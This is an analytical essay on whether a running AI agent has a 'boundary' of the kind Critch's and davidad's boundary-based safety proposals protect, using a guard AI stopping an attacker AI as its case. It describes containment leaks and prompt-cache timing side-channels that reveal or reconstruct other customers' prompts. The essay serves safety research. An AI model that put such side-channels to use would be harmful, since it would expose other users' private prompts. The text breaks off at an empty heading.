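# Whether a running AI system has a boundary of the kind that boundary-based safety proposals protect

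## What boundary-based safety proposals say, and what an AI system is made of

Boundary-based safety proposals are a small family of ideas in AI safety research. They rest on the claim that much of what people fear from powerful AI systems, from killing to mind control, amounts to one system forcing its way across the boundary of another. A boundary in this sense is the part of a system through which nearly all influence between its inside and the rest of the world passes, and it need not be a wall or a skin. Researchers hope to find boundaries by measuring how information flows. On this view, an AI system that respected people's boundaries would be most of the way to being safe.

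The proposals usually cast the AI system as the party that might do harm, but an AI system can also be the target. Suppose one has broken into a company's network and is copying customer records. A second AI system guards the network, and its designers have given it a rule never to violate a boundary. The guard can cut the attacker's connection, kill the program that drives it or, with access to the right machine, overwrite its memory. Whether any of this breaks the rule depends on whether the attacker, which consists of numbers in the memory of somebody's chips, has a boundary and whether the rule protects it.

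### Where the proposals come from

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in four posts between July and December 2022. He started from bargaining, where a negotiator can refuse a bad deal only if they can walk away to a home or territory that the other side leaves alone. The usual axioms of game theory leave out whatever protects that place. His examples of boundaries, which Chris Lakin (2023) collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard, a national border and the firewall around a local computer network, so the concept covered digital things early on. Critch wants to use boundaries where safety researchers usually use preferences. For example, someone can leave a bacterium alone by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what it wants or whether it wants anything.

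David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made the idea part of a larger plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). People and AI services would together build a model of the world that humans can understand, write down in its terms what must not happen, and then train AI systems whose behaviour a formal checker can bound against both the model and the prohibitions. A full specification of human values looks out of reach, but davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that the plan doesn't need one ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). Under this hypothesis, there is some set of features of how the future unfolds, simple enough for people to understand, such that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero, and technology within reach of present science can keep them there. Each feature can score at most zero, which means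 that nothing of the forbidden kind happened, and a negative score measures how badly things went.

The property he is looking for would require more than that AI not kill everyone, but less than everything humanity would endorse if it knew more and thought for longer. He has compared the task to protecting someone's hearing, since an engineer who knows nothing about music can still keep the sound below 80 decibels. He became optimistic because of work on boundaries by Critch and by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies how to draw the line between an agent and its environment.

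According to the account in Lakin's compilation, a rule against crossing boundaries would cover violence and pandemics, but it probably gives an AI system no way to stop people dying of cancer, which grows inside a person's boundary. davidad accepts this limit. In March 2024 he added a note that Safeguarded AI, his later programme at the British research agency ARIA, had largely superseded the 2022 draft. In his dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he still wanted boundaries in order to "formalise injunctions against doing harm", and he agreed that a few separate requirements, such as clean air and water, would be needed as well.

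Lakin, who has done much of the explaining and prefers the word "membrane", suggested in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that an agent's safety might largely consist in preserving its membrane. He offered this as a bare minimum, not a full account of safety, and the minimum is narrow. In the comments under the post, davidad was asked whether destroying all of a man's food sources without touching him would pierce the man's membrane. He replied "almost surely not", which is why he wants extra guarantees of food and water. Pouring concrete around the man's house with him inside probably would pierce it, since he could no longer walk out of his front door as people ordinarily can.

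### Markov blankets

Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, defined boundary violations as "infiltration across human Markov blankets". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables it surrounds statistically independent of those outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988.

A heater controlled by a temperature sensor gives a simple example of a Markov blanket. Suppose half of all nights are cold, the sensor reads the weather correctly nine times in ten, and the heater runs exactly when the sensor reads "cold". Someone who knows only the weather can guess fairly well whether the heater is on. The weather carries about 0.53 bits of information about the heater, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. But once that person has seen the sensor reading, knowing the weather doesn't improve the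 guess. If the sensor reads "cold", the heater is on, even on a warm night. The weather affects the heater only through the sensor, so the sensor is a Markov blanket between them.

Suppose now that on one cold night in five, frost shorts a relay and the heater comes on whatever the sensor reads. Knowing the weather then helps a little in predicting the heater, even after one has seen the sensor. The blanket still blocks nearly everything, but it leaks about 0.035 bits a night on average. Information theorists call the size of this leak conditional mutual information and write it I(X; Y | Z), the number of bits about X that an observer who already knows Z gains from learning Y.

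Pearl also used the term "Markov boundary" for a Markov blanket that would stop being one if any variable were removed. As the philosopher of mind Andy Clark explains in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, a variable can lie within many blankets, some nested inside others, and the Markov boundary is the smallest of them. The term can mislead because Critch's boundary has to meet several further conditions.

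### Critch's definition

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system by four properties. It is:

- (a) a part of the world, with
- (b) a boundary, meaning a subsystem that approximately cuts off direct causal influence between another subsystem, the inside (Critch's word is "viscera"), and everything else, where
- (c) the boundary divides into active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward, and
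- (d) the boundary and the inside together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties, this one included.

For (a), Critch models the whole world as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present state. Each state includes every detail of the world at one moment, and a transition rule assigns a probability to each possible next state. He knows that this model leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics but doubts that the omission matters.

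He then splits each state into four components. V is the inside, E is the environment, and the boundary between them consists of A (action), the features that the inside mainly controls, and P (perception), the features that the environment mainly controls. The components must cover the whole state without overlapping, but they need not correspond to regions of space. Lakin's example is a light shining into someone's eyes. The light belongs to E and activates the eyes, which belong to P and send a signal to the brain, in V. In this scheme, the environment cannot act directly on the inside or the actions, and the inside cannot act directly on the perceptions or the environment.

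Real systems only approximate this, so Critch measures the departure in each direction:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) )

The subscript t counts time steps, and φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. I is the conditional mutual information from the heater example. Agg is any method of combining the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum.

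Infiltration is the number of bits by which knowing the environment would improve a prediction of a system's inside and actions one step later, for an observer who already knows its present inside, actions and perceptions. Ideally, a letter that someone reads adds nothing, because its influence passes through the eyes, whose state the observer already knows as part of the system's perceptions, while a bullet adds a great deal. Exfiltration measures how much knowing the inside would improve a prediction of the next perceptions and environment, for an observer who already knows the present actions, perceptions and environment. A scanner that read thoughts directly from a brain would raise exfiltration.

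The choice of Agg can greatly change the result. An intrusion that puts 1,000 bits into a system during one step in a million adds a thousandth of a bit to the average but sets the maximum at 1,000 or higher, which is a good reason to use the maximum in a rule against break-ins. Critch also gives no threshold below which a boundary counts as intact. Infiltration and exfiltration are both zero only for a perfect boundary, and people do not have one, since, as Lakin observes, viruses get in and brain waves leak out.

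Condition (d) also requires a decision rule, a function that takes V, A and P at one moment, without access to E, and gives probabilities for V and A at the next. The rule fits a system well when its predictions stay close to what the system does. Critch proves that a perfect fit at every step implies zero infiltration. Fit does not depend on how clever the system is, so a rule that exactly describes a foolish organism fits perfectly. Critch writes about living systems, but he mentions a neural network, with its weights as the parameters, as one form the rule could take, so the mathematics does not exclude AI systems at the outset.

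The definition also requires the system's decisions to preserve it as the kind of system the rule describes, with its boundary in place and its inward and outward channels still distinct. Critch concedes that this is somewhat circular and likens it to a fixed point. He defends it on the ground that systems which perpetuate themselves last longer and so make up more of the world. The environment must also be hospitable, and he describes it with a matching rule that works exactly when exfiltration is zero. A system with a hospitable environment in this sense has what a biologist would call a niche.

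### The parts of a running agent

To apply any of this to an AI attacker, we need to list the attacker's parts. The attacker is probably an agent that runs on a large language model, and one turn of its work goes as follows.

Suppose the agent has just listed the files on a server it has entered. The harness, an ordinary program, adds the list to the context, the text the model is working from: its instructions, its earlier output and the results of past commands. The harness sends the context to a data centre, where accelerator chips hold the weights, numbers set in training that do not change while the model runs. Layer by layer, the chips combine the text and weights into temporary numbers called activations, ending with a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The data centre caches some activations to avoid recomputing them for the next word. The sampler, a short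 piece of conventional code, then picks a word according to the probabilities. The word joins the context and the computation repeats until the model has written, for example, a command to copy a file. The harness detects the command, runs it and adds the result to the context.

| Part | Where it sits | How long it lasts | Who else uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Chip memory, usually across several chips, with further copies on disk and in other data centres | Until someone deletes the last copy | Everyone who uses the model |
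| Activations and cache | Chip memory; the cache may spill into ordinary memory or onto disk | Activations for a moment, the cache for minutes or hours | Usually nobody, though requests with the same opening text can share part of a cache |
| Context | The harness's memory or a database, with a copy on the server during each call | As long as the harness or its operator keeps it | Other agents, if they exchange text |
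| Sampler | The server that runs the model | One brief step per word | Every request to that server |
| Harness | A laptop, a rented machine or the model provider's own cloud | While its process runs | Sometimes a group of agents that it coordinates |
| Chips | A data centre | Years | Many unrelated customers at the same moment |

The arrangement is odd compared with that of a cell. The harness and the chips may be in different countries and belong to different companies. The weights that produce the attacker's next command may at the same moment be producing a stranger's school essay, or the defender's next move if both agents run on the same model. The server can delete the cache at any time and rebuild it from the context and the weights, even though the cache looks like the agent's most private part and the nearest thing it has to a train of thought. The chips also handle many requests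 in one batch, and because computer arithmetic rounds its results, the size of the batch can slightly change the numbers the model computes for any one customer. The batch can therefore influence the agent without going through its context.

Calculating infiltration for such an agent requires first assigning each of these parts to V, A, P or E. More than one assignment looks reasonable, particularly for the weights and the context.

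### Having a boundary and having protection

Finding that infiltration and exfiltration are both low under a given assignment shows only how influence flows. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers describe living things in terms of Markov blankets. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which draws on their work, cautions that a blanket indicates one possible division of a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". Whether a defender should respect an attacker's boundary depends on what the rule is for, which cannot be determined by measuring information flow. Bacteria, for example, are a standard case of things with boundaries, but doctors still prescribe antibiotics to kill them.

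The proposals disagree on whom the rule covers. Critch writes about living systems of every size, up to nations. According to Lakin's compilation, davidad's favourite goal in January 2023 was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which introduces the idea of a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. Critch also distinguishes crossing a covered system's boundary from violating it, which overrides the system's own way of deciding.

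The rule restrains the defender only if the attacker has a boundary and the rule protects it. If today's agents lack a boundary because of how companies run them, an engineer could give them one with a different harness or dedicated chips, and the rule would then restrain the defender even though no one had decided that it should. If the agents have a boundary but the rule doesn't protect it, changing the hardware would leave the defender free to act. Evidence that such an agent has interests of its own could change that, but information flow across its boundary would not provide this evidence.

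## The view that an AI system's inputs and outputs form its boundary

While a language model runs, the outside world ordinarily affects it only through the text it receives. (Images and sound count as text here, because the server turns them into the same kind of numbers.) The model affects the outside world only by producing text that a harness or a person acts on. On this view, engineers have already built and documented the AI system's boundary, so researchers don't need to look for it. The input is P, the output is A, and whatever lies between them is V.

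Critch's own text gives this view some support. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he remarks that the passive and active parts of a boundary could also be called "input" and "output", although he prefers his own terms. He also listed problems in AI safety that a good definition of boundaries should help to solve. The first was AI containment, the problem of confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a few restricted output channels. Anyone who designs such confinement assumes that the system has an inside and only a few ways out.

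An AI system's inputs and outputs form a cleaner boundary than a person's skin does. A harness can keep a complete, ordered log of the words that go into the model and come out of it. Heat, X-rays, alcohol and viruses all get inside a person without passing through the senses, and nobody could list every such route. Skin also mixes perception with action, because the palm that pushes a door also feels it.

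### Placing each part

To make the view precise, let one time step be the writing of one word or word fragment. The assignment below suits the view best, but others are possible, and people who think that a boundary depends on the modeller's choices emphasize them.

| Part | Place | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the harness sends to the model | P | The harness, its operator and the outside world determine it |
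| Words that the model emits | A | The inside determines them, and the harness acts on nothing else |
| Weights | V | They shape every output, and no input changes them while the model runs |
| Activations and cache | V | The chips compute them from the weights and the text |
| Sampler, with its random numbers | V | The random numbers help to pick each word |
| Context | P for text from outside, A for the model's own words, E for the harness's stored copy | Its contents have different origins |
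| Harness | E | It carries out commands and writes the next input |
| Chips | V for the numbers they hold for this request, E for the rest, including the power supply and other customers' requests | The same machine serves many people |

The length of the step matters, though Critch doubts that it is crucial and mentions that later work could add a setting for it. If one step were long enough for the harness to deliver a message and for the chips to process it, the message would be in E at the start of the step and its effects would be in V at the end, so the formula would count ordinary reading as infiltration. With steps of one word, the message can stay in P for a step before it affects V. A model therefore has a natural step length, which a human being lacks.

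The sampler is hard to place. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a note that writes a language model as a causal model, treats the random numbers used for sampling as outside variables, like the input text. This is a normal choice in causal modelling, but it would break the boundary. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and a random number already in E will decide between them. Someone who knew only V, A and P could not predict the word with certainty, but someone who also knew E could. The difference is 0.469 bits for that word. Moving the random numbers into V reduces the difference to zero, and the move is reasonable if each request has its own random number generator.

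The weights are part of V, but they also serve other users, so they influence the environment without passing through this agent's output. The formula still gives zero exfiltration, because it assumes an observer who already knows E. E contains copies of the weights on disk, so looking inside V tells that observer nothing new about them. The formula can therefore miss influence that gives the observer no new information.

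### Conditions (a) to (c)

Condition (a), that the system is part of the world, holds because weights and activations are physical states of memory chips.

Condition (b) requires the boundary to cut off nearly all direct influence between the inside and everything else. Under the assignment in the table, the next word and the next state of the cache follow from the weights, the present cache, the text and the random number. An observer who knows V, A and P knows all of these, so E adds no information and infiltration is zero. Direct influence in the outward direction is blocked in the same way. Two different patterns of activations that end in the same command have the same effect on the server that the agent has entered, because the harness receives only the command.

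That argument leaves out the power supply, the program that schedules work on the chips and anyone with an administrator's password. All of them can change V without sending any text. The provider can also replace the weights between two calls, which would change most of the inside. In an ordinary session these things stay steady and contribute few bits, so the condition holds approximately, which is all Critch requires.

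*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is part of its environment. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Any patch of the grid has a boundary, the ring of cells around it, and predicting the patch further ahead requires a wider ring. An agent is a patch that computes. It has an input, an output and an internal state, with one function that produces the output and another that updates the internal state.

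They prove that if, over some number of steps, only the input cells can affect the internal state from outside, the patch behaves exactly like a textbook agent, which has memory and acts in a world it only partly observes. The two functions play much the same role as Critch's decision rule. The view therefore has good formal support, as long as the condition holds. But the theorem doesn't cover leaks, such as a power switch that can affect the internal state without being part of the input. It supports the view for the idealised machine in the table, and how far a machine in a data centre departs from that ideal has to be measured.

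Condition (c) requires a clean split between inward and outward features. In the comments under Critch's post, Garrabrant called this split especially unrealistic and thought that some features would seem to belong to both sides or to neither. Critch answered that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

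An AI system mostly avoids this difficulty, since the sampler picks the output and the harness supplies the input. The exceptions are minor. For example, some services have let developers write the opening words of the model's reply, which the model then continues as though it had written them. This text looks like output (A) but comes from the environment (E), so the natural fix is to count it as input (P).

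### What a stop command scores

So far nobody has interfered with the agent. Now suppose that the agent is an attacker and a guard wants to end its process. Somewhere on the server there is a stop flag that never appears in the attacker's input. At each step the flag goes up with probability 0.1, and if it is up, the attacker is gone by the next step. An observer who knows V, A and P can say only that the attacker will probably still be running one step later. An observer who also knows E can look at the flag and be certain. The infiltration is the difference between them:

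0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

This is the score for each step that the attacker begins alive. The attacker may already be dead by a later step, so the expected score falls by a tenth every step, from 0.469 to 0.422 to 0.380. The attacker lasts ten steps on average, which gives a total of 4.69 bits. The same killing therefore scores about 0.005 bits per step when averaged over a run of 1,000 steps, but 0.469 bits when scored by the maximum.

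Small changes to the story move the score a long way:

| What happens | Highest score in one step (bits) | Total (bits) | Average over 1,000 steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stop, probability 0.1 at each step | 0.469 | 4.69 | 0.005 |
| Hidden stop, probability 0.5 at each step | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Hidden stop, certain to come at step 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop with probability 0.1, counted as part of P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
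| Hidden flip of one unimportant digit in the cache, probability 0.1 at each step | 0.469 | 469 | 0.469 |

A guard that is certain to kill the attacker gets a perfect score, because if the attacker stops at step 10 in every possible history, E provides no further information. A guard that tosses a coin at each step gets the worst score for any single step, though it kills the attacker just the same. Flipping a digit too small to change any word adds up to a hundred times as many bits as the killing, because the agent survives and the bits keep accumulating.

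Infiltration measures uncertainty and reflects damage only by accident. A rule that capped only infiltration would let a guard kill anything, as long as it killed on a predictable schedule. Critch never claimed that infiltration alone measures harm, and his condition (d), which requires a system's decisions to keep it going, is meant to help account for harm. But proposals such as Lakin's, which define a violation as infiltration across a Markov blanket, face the problem directly.

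The other zero depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the harness's manual lists the stop flag as one of the agent's inputs, the flag belongs to P. Knowing E then adds nothing to what the observer already knows, so the score drops to zero, although the attacker stops at the same moment and for the same reason. Such relabelling would seem absurd for a human being, since nobody would accept that a bullet is a perception because a manual lists it as one. It is harder to dismiss for software, because a manual does settle what counts as an input to a program.

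### Testing by intervention

A participant in the online discussion of Critch's posts traced the first of these problems to φ, the probability distribution over histories of the world, which somebody has to choose. The participant's example was Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life in which stable patterns called gliders move around. If φ contains only a lone glider in an empty world, almost any way of dividing that world will have low infiltration, because there is nothing to get in. If φ also includes bullets, scarce food and other patterns, only a division that follows the glider will have low infiltration. This agrees with the intuition that a glider has a boundary because it survives such encounters. But under a φ in which everything dissolves into noise, nothing would have a boundary, and Critch's formula gives no basis for choosing among these distributions.

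The proposed repair is to write down the world's stable mechanisms as a causal model and then test the boundary by intervention. An intervention means setting one variable by hand, holding the others fixed, and checking what changes. In the model of the guard and the attacker, the test is to raise the stop flag while leaving V, A and P alone. The attacker stops, so an arrow runs from E to V around the boundary. The result is the same when the guard follows a timetable, because the test doesn't depend on the guard's habits.

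The proposal does not include a formula, but Critch's can be adapted to it. If an experimenter sets the flag by tossing a fair coin instead of leaving it to the guard, knowing the flag gives exactly one bit of information about whether a running attacker will survive the next step. This holds for the guard with the timetable, the guard that acts at random and a guard that never acts.

That last case is awkward because an intervention shows only that a route into the system exists. Every machine with a power switch has such a route, and so does every person, since a bullet would enter the body if someone fired one. Applying a rule against harm requires knowing whether somebody has used the route, which takes a further comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Interventions also don't determine where to draw the boundary. If the flag belongs to P, raising it by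 hand still stops the attacker, but the influence then arrives through the proper channel and counts as perception.

The repair handles the certain stop correctly. It also counts the weights' influence on strangers' replies, which the exfiltration formula scores at zero, because changing the weights in chip memory by hand, while leaving the copies on disk alone, would change those replies. The participant who proposed all this guessed that one number would not be enough in the end, and that boundaries need separate measures for information and for causal influence.

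### Testing by prediction error

davidad's answer, given in the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, brings in the missing comparison. He treats a boundary as a division of an abstract model, a simplified picture of causes and effects that leaves out most physical detail. An action pierces the boundary if it makes that abstract model predict worse than it would have done without the action. The yardstick is the best rival model that uses the same four parts but allows influence to jump between any of them.

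In the abstract model of an AI agent, the agent's next word and next state depend only on the weights, the text and the random numbers. The rival model may also use the stop flag. Suppose that agents of this type crash for no visible reason once in 1,000 steps, and that the abstract model includes this rate. When the guard raises the hidden flag, the agent stops. The abstract model gave this outcome a probability of 0.001, which is a surprise of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The rival model gave it a probability of 1, so its surprise is zero. The guard's action caused this gap of about 10 bits, so the action pierces the boundary. As before, it makes no difference whether the guard had a timetable.

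This verdict depends on fixing the abstract model in advance, based on how such agents ordinarily run. Refitting the model to histories that include the guard changes the gap. For the guard that strikes with probability 0.1, the refitted model has a surprise of 3.32 bits when the stop comes and 0.15 bits when it doesn't. The average is 0.469 bits, which equals Critch's infiltration, and if the stop is certain, the gap disappears. Most of what davidad's test adds is therefore the choice of a normal state of affairs to compare with. Critch's measure of how badly a decision rule describes a system makes a similar comparison, and it would also register a scheduled stop as long as the schedule is not part of the rule.

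Asking what would have happened without the action has a drawback. davidad added that if the man shut in his house by concrete was already in effect a prisoner, more concrete would create no further error. By the same reasoning, a guard that kills an attacker one step before the operator was going to close the session anyway has pierced almost none of the attacker's boundary. The test also finds no piercing when a technician replaces a faulty memory chip, even though the repair reaches into V, because the abstract model predicts better afterwards. That result seems right, whereas infiltration alone would not distinguish the repair from sabotage.

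davidad's test also applies to text, which infiltration lets through automatically. In his view ordinary speech doesn't pierce a person's boundary, but a sound that damages the hearer might, and so might a stimulus outside the conditions under which the senses normally operate. The guard in the example has a similar choice. It could plant a file that tells the attacker to give up, which is ordinary input even if it works. Or it could plant a string of symbols tuned to throw the model into gibberish, which no sensible abstract model would predict. Infiltration is zero in both cases because the text arrives through P, while on davidad's test the gibberish probably counts as piercing. He admits that the area between these extremes is a weak point, with advertising as his example. For AI agents, which can meet manipulative text on any web page that they open, the area is large.

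However, if the agent's documentation lists the stop flag as an input, the abstract model includes the flag from the start and predicts the stop correctly, so no boundary is pierced. Neither repair changes this result.

### Leaks into the model

The case for the interface also depends on how well real machines fit the table. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. At that setting the sampler always picks the most likely word, so every answer should have been identical. The lab got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

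The answers differed because of rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order used on the chips depends partly on how many requests they are processing together, which depends on how busy the server is. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 word fragments. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and from there the differences could grow.

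In the table's terms, server load belongs to E, and it changed A without passing through P. The counts allow a rough estimate of how much information got in. The split at the 103rd fragment accounts for 0.067 bits. The whole answer varied across 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times in 1,000, which gives between 4.1 and 6.2 bits, or 0.004 to 0.006 bits for each of the answer's 1,000 fragments. The hidden stop command averaged about 0.005 bits per fragment over a run of the same length. This measure therefore gives about the same value to a few harmless variations in a biography as to the destruction of the agent.

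The leak is tiny compared with the main channel, which can carry up to about 16,600 bits in an input of 1,000 fragments if the vocabulary has 100,000. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the differences come from the order in which the chips do a request's own sums, and that those sums don't use values from other people's requests. The agent's output can therefore depend on how many other requests share its chips, but not on what those requests contain.

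*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined the probabilities that several models give to words on different types of chip. It found that the effect is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A busy server will therefore hardly ever change the next command of an agent that is almost sure of it, but it might change whether an undecided agent copies a file or leaves it alone. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same pattern at temperature zero, where the chosen word can flip if the two top scores are close.

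The problem remains even when a request has the chips to itself. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and compared answers computed from scratch with answers computed using a cache. The answers could still differ, and they differed more when the model's numbers were stored with fewer digits, as providers often do to save memory. Whether the cache still holds the opening of a conversation depends on how the server manages its memory, which is part of E. So deleting a cache, which should make no difference because the server can rebuild it, sometimes changes what the agent does.

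Engineers can close this leak. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some tuning. *CoRun* (2026) achieves the same guarantee by controlling the size and shape of the batches that the chips receive, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than the rewritten arithmetic. The leak is therefore a poor objection to the view, because a provider that accepts slower processing can stop other requests from affecting a model's internal computation, whereas nobody can alter human skin to keep out X-rays.

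Many providers may not want to make every output exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* points out that most uses of a model don't need this and that some benefit from variety, so providing it for every request would be wasteful. An agent's inward boundary can therefore be tight on one service and slightly porous on another, even with the same weights and harness.

### Leaks out of the model

davidad argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that an operator can keep facts about the outside world from reaching a computation with fairly elementary precautions, such as denying it a clock, a network and randomness, but leaks in the outward direction need other measures. The clearest outward leak from language models involves the cache. When a request opens with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse the earlier cache and reply sooner. If different customers share the cache, one customer can time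 the replies and learn something about another.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account acted as the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt that began with the first 95 per cent of those letters, and the researchers measured how long the first word of the reply took to arrive. They compared these times with the times for fresh random prompts, 250 of each, and counted a service as caching only if the chance of a false alarm was below one in a hundred million. Eight services cached prompts, and seven of them shared the cache among all their customers. After the researchers reported their findings to the companies, at least five made changes.

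The audit found that a fast reply shows somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This is less than reading other users' prompts, as people sometimes describe it, because it helps an eavesdropper only if they can guess the opening. Individual timings were also noisy. But *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an ordinary customer, with no access to the server, can send a series of probes and work out which pieces of text are present in other people's prompts. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), three separate attacks had reconstructed victims' prompts with 100 per cent success, and all three relied on the server looking up cached text without checking whose it was.

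That paper proposes to tie each cache entry to the customer who created it. The drawback is that customers could no longer benefit from one another's caches, though the paper claims its design can keep much of the sharing. *Mirage* (2026) is less optimistic about simple remedies. Separate caches remove the savings that made sharing attractive, and hiding the signal completely would require delaying every fast reply to match the slowest ordinary ones. Providers therefore have a lasting commercial reason to leave some of the outward leak open.

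Critch's formula gives close to zero bits of exfiltration for this leak, even though the stranger may have learned something private. The leak looks like exfiltration because the cache belongs to V and a stranger in E learns from it without any word passing through A. But the formula assumes an observer who already knows everything in E, including the harness's copy of the prompt and the server's records of which cache entries exist. That observer learns almost nothing new from the cache.

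An intervention gives a more sensible answer. If someone deletes the cache entry by hand and changes nothing else, the stranger's reply arrives more slowly, so V influences E without going through A. Counting the leak in bits would require measuring what the stranger learns relative to what the stranger already knew, rather than what a perfect observer of the environment knows.

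## The view that the boundary depends on the model chosen

In the case of the guard's stop flag, rewriting one line of a manual reduced the score for the same killing to zero. On the view in this section, neither version of the manual is wrong, because there is no single fact about where an AI system ends. Different models draw its boundary in different places, and people choose among them to suit their purposes. Anyone who thinks that boundaries are features of the world, however, has to say that one version is wrong.

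### A blanket for everything

The case for this view starts from Pearl's way of finding a Markov blanket. He draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its arrows point to) and its children's other parents.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or the neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours phone the owner when they hear it. The Markov blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Someone who knows all four learns nothing more about the movement from the phone calls. The surge is included because it could also explain why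 the alarm is ringing.

The procedure for finding a Markov blanket works on any set of variables. In a graph of a data centre, it finds a blanket around a chip, a running program, a conversation or the whole building, and also around half a chip together with a fan in another room. Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, who work in Friston's tradition, concede this in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. Every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, so having a blanket can't be what makes something an object.

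A further problem is that a blanket can include something outside the system. Bruineberg and colleagues consider the knee-jerk reflex, in which either a tap from a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make certain spinal neurons fire. Since the hammer and the command are both parents of that firing, the hammer is on the command's blanket, and Friston's way of classifying blanket states would make it one of the patient's own sensory states.

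The guard's stop flag is like the hammer. The flag and the attacker's present state together determine the attacker's next state, so the flag is part of the attacker's Markov blanket regardless of what is in the manual. Pearl's recipe includes everything that acts directly on the inside, so nothing outside the blanket can affect the inside without going through it. Lakin's definition of a violation as infiltration across a Markov blanket is therefore meaningful only if somebody fixes the boundary beforehand and accepts that it may leak. Critch's formulas do use a boundary fixed this way, but he then can't use Pearl's recipe to decide where to put it.

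### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is the set of variables in a model that matter for estimating another variable. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be the actual border between an organism and its surroundings. On a map, a river stands for a real river, but a contour line doesn't stand for a line on the hillside. They accuse much of the literature on Friston's theory of making a similar mistake by treating features of a model as borders in the world.

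They trace the confusion to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles drift through a fluid, push and pull on one another at short range, and settle into a clump. Friston took the eight most densely coupled particles as the inside and used a graph of which particles affect which to find their blanket. The result looks like a cell with a membrane, but it depended on several choices. Friston stipulated the number eight, and his graph included the simulation's electrochemical influences but not its mechanical forces. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different graph. And because all the forces were short-range, the blanket was almost bound to form a ring around the chosen eight.

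Someone modelling a data centre faces the same choices. In a graph of which components exchange numbers most intensively, the densest cluster would probably be a group of chips processing many customers' conversations. In a graph of which programs send each other text, the cluster would instead be the attacker's harness and the model it calls.

Statisticians often choose the model that predicts the data best without needless complexity, but someone has to choose the data first. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that nobody can model the firing of single neurons from brain scans that record only much larger blocks of tissue. Likewise, the harness's log contains only text, so the best model of the log will place the boundary at the text. The data centre's scheduling records contain requests, batches and blocks of memory, and the best model of those will place the boundary somewhere else.

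Even the place where perception begins is uncertain. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Anderson's (2017) worry that if perception starts with the last cause before the brain, a person perceives only the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate. A language model has a similar chain. The harness sends text, the server turns it into a list of numbers that stand for word fragments, the chips turn those into longer lists of numbers, and all of them exist as electric charges in memory. Any of these could be P. Suppose a guard with access to the server alters the list of numbers after the text has left the harness. The guard has shown the attacker something false if P is the list, but has bypassed the attacker's perception and reached inside it if P is the text.

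Bruineberg and colleagues claim that the mathematics doesn't support realism about boundaries without further premises, and that nobody had yet argued for those premises. They don't claim to have refuted realism. Someone could still hold that the world literally is a network of blankets, or that blankets in a good model represent real borders. One proposal was to count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy, the quantity that Friston says every self-organising system must keep low. This excludes few systems, because even a Watt governor, the spinning weights that regulate a steam engine's speed, fits the description.

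### Replies from the commentaries

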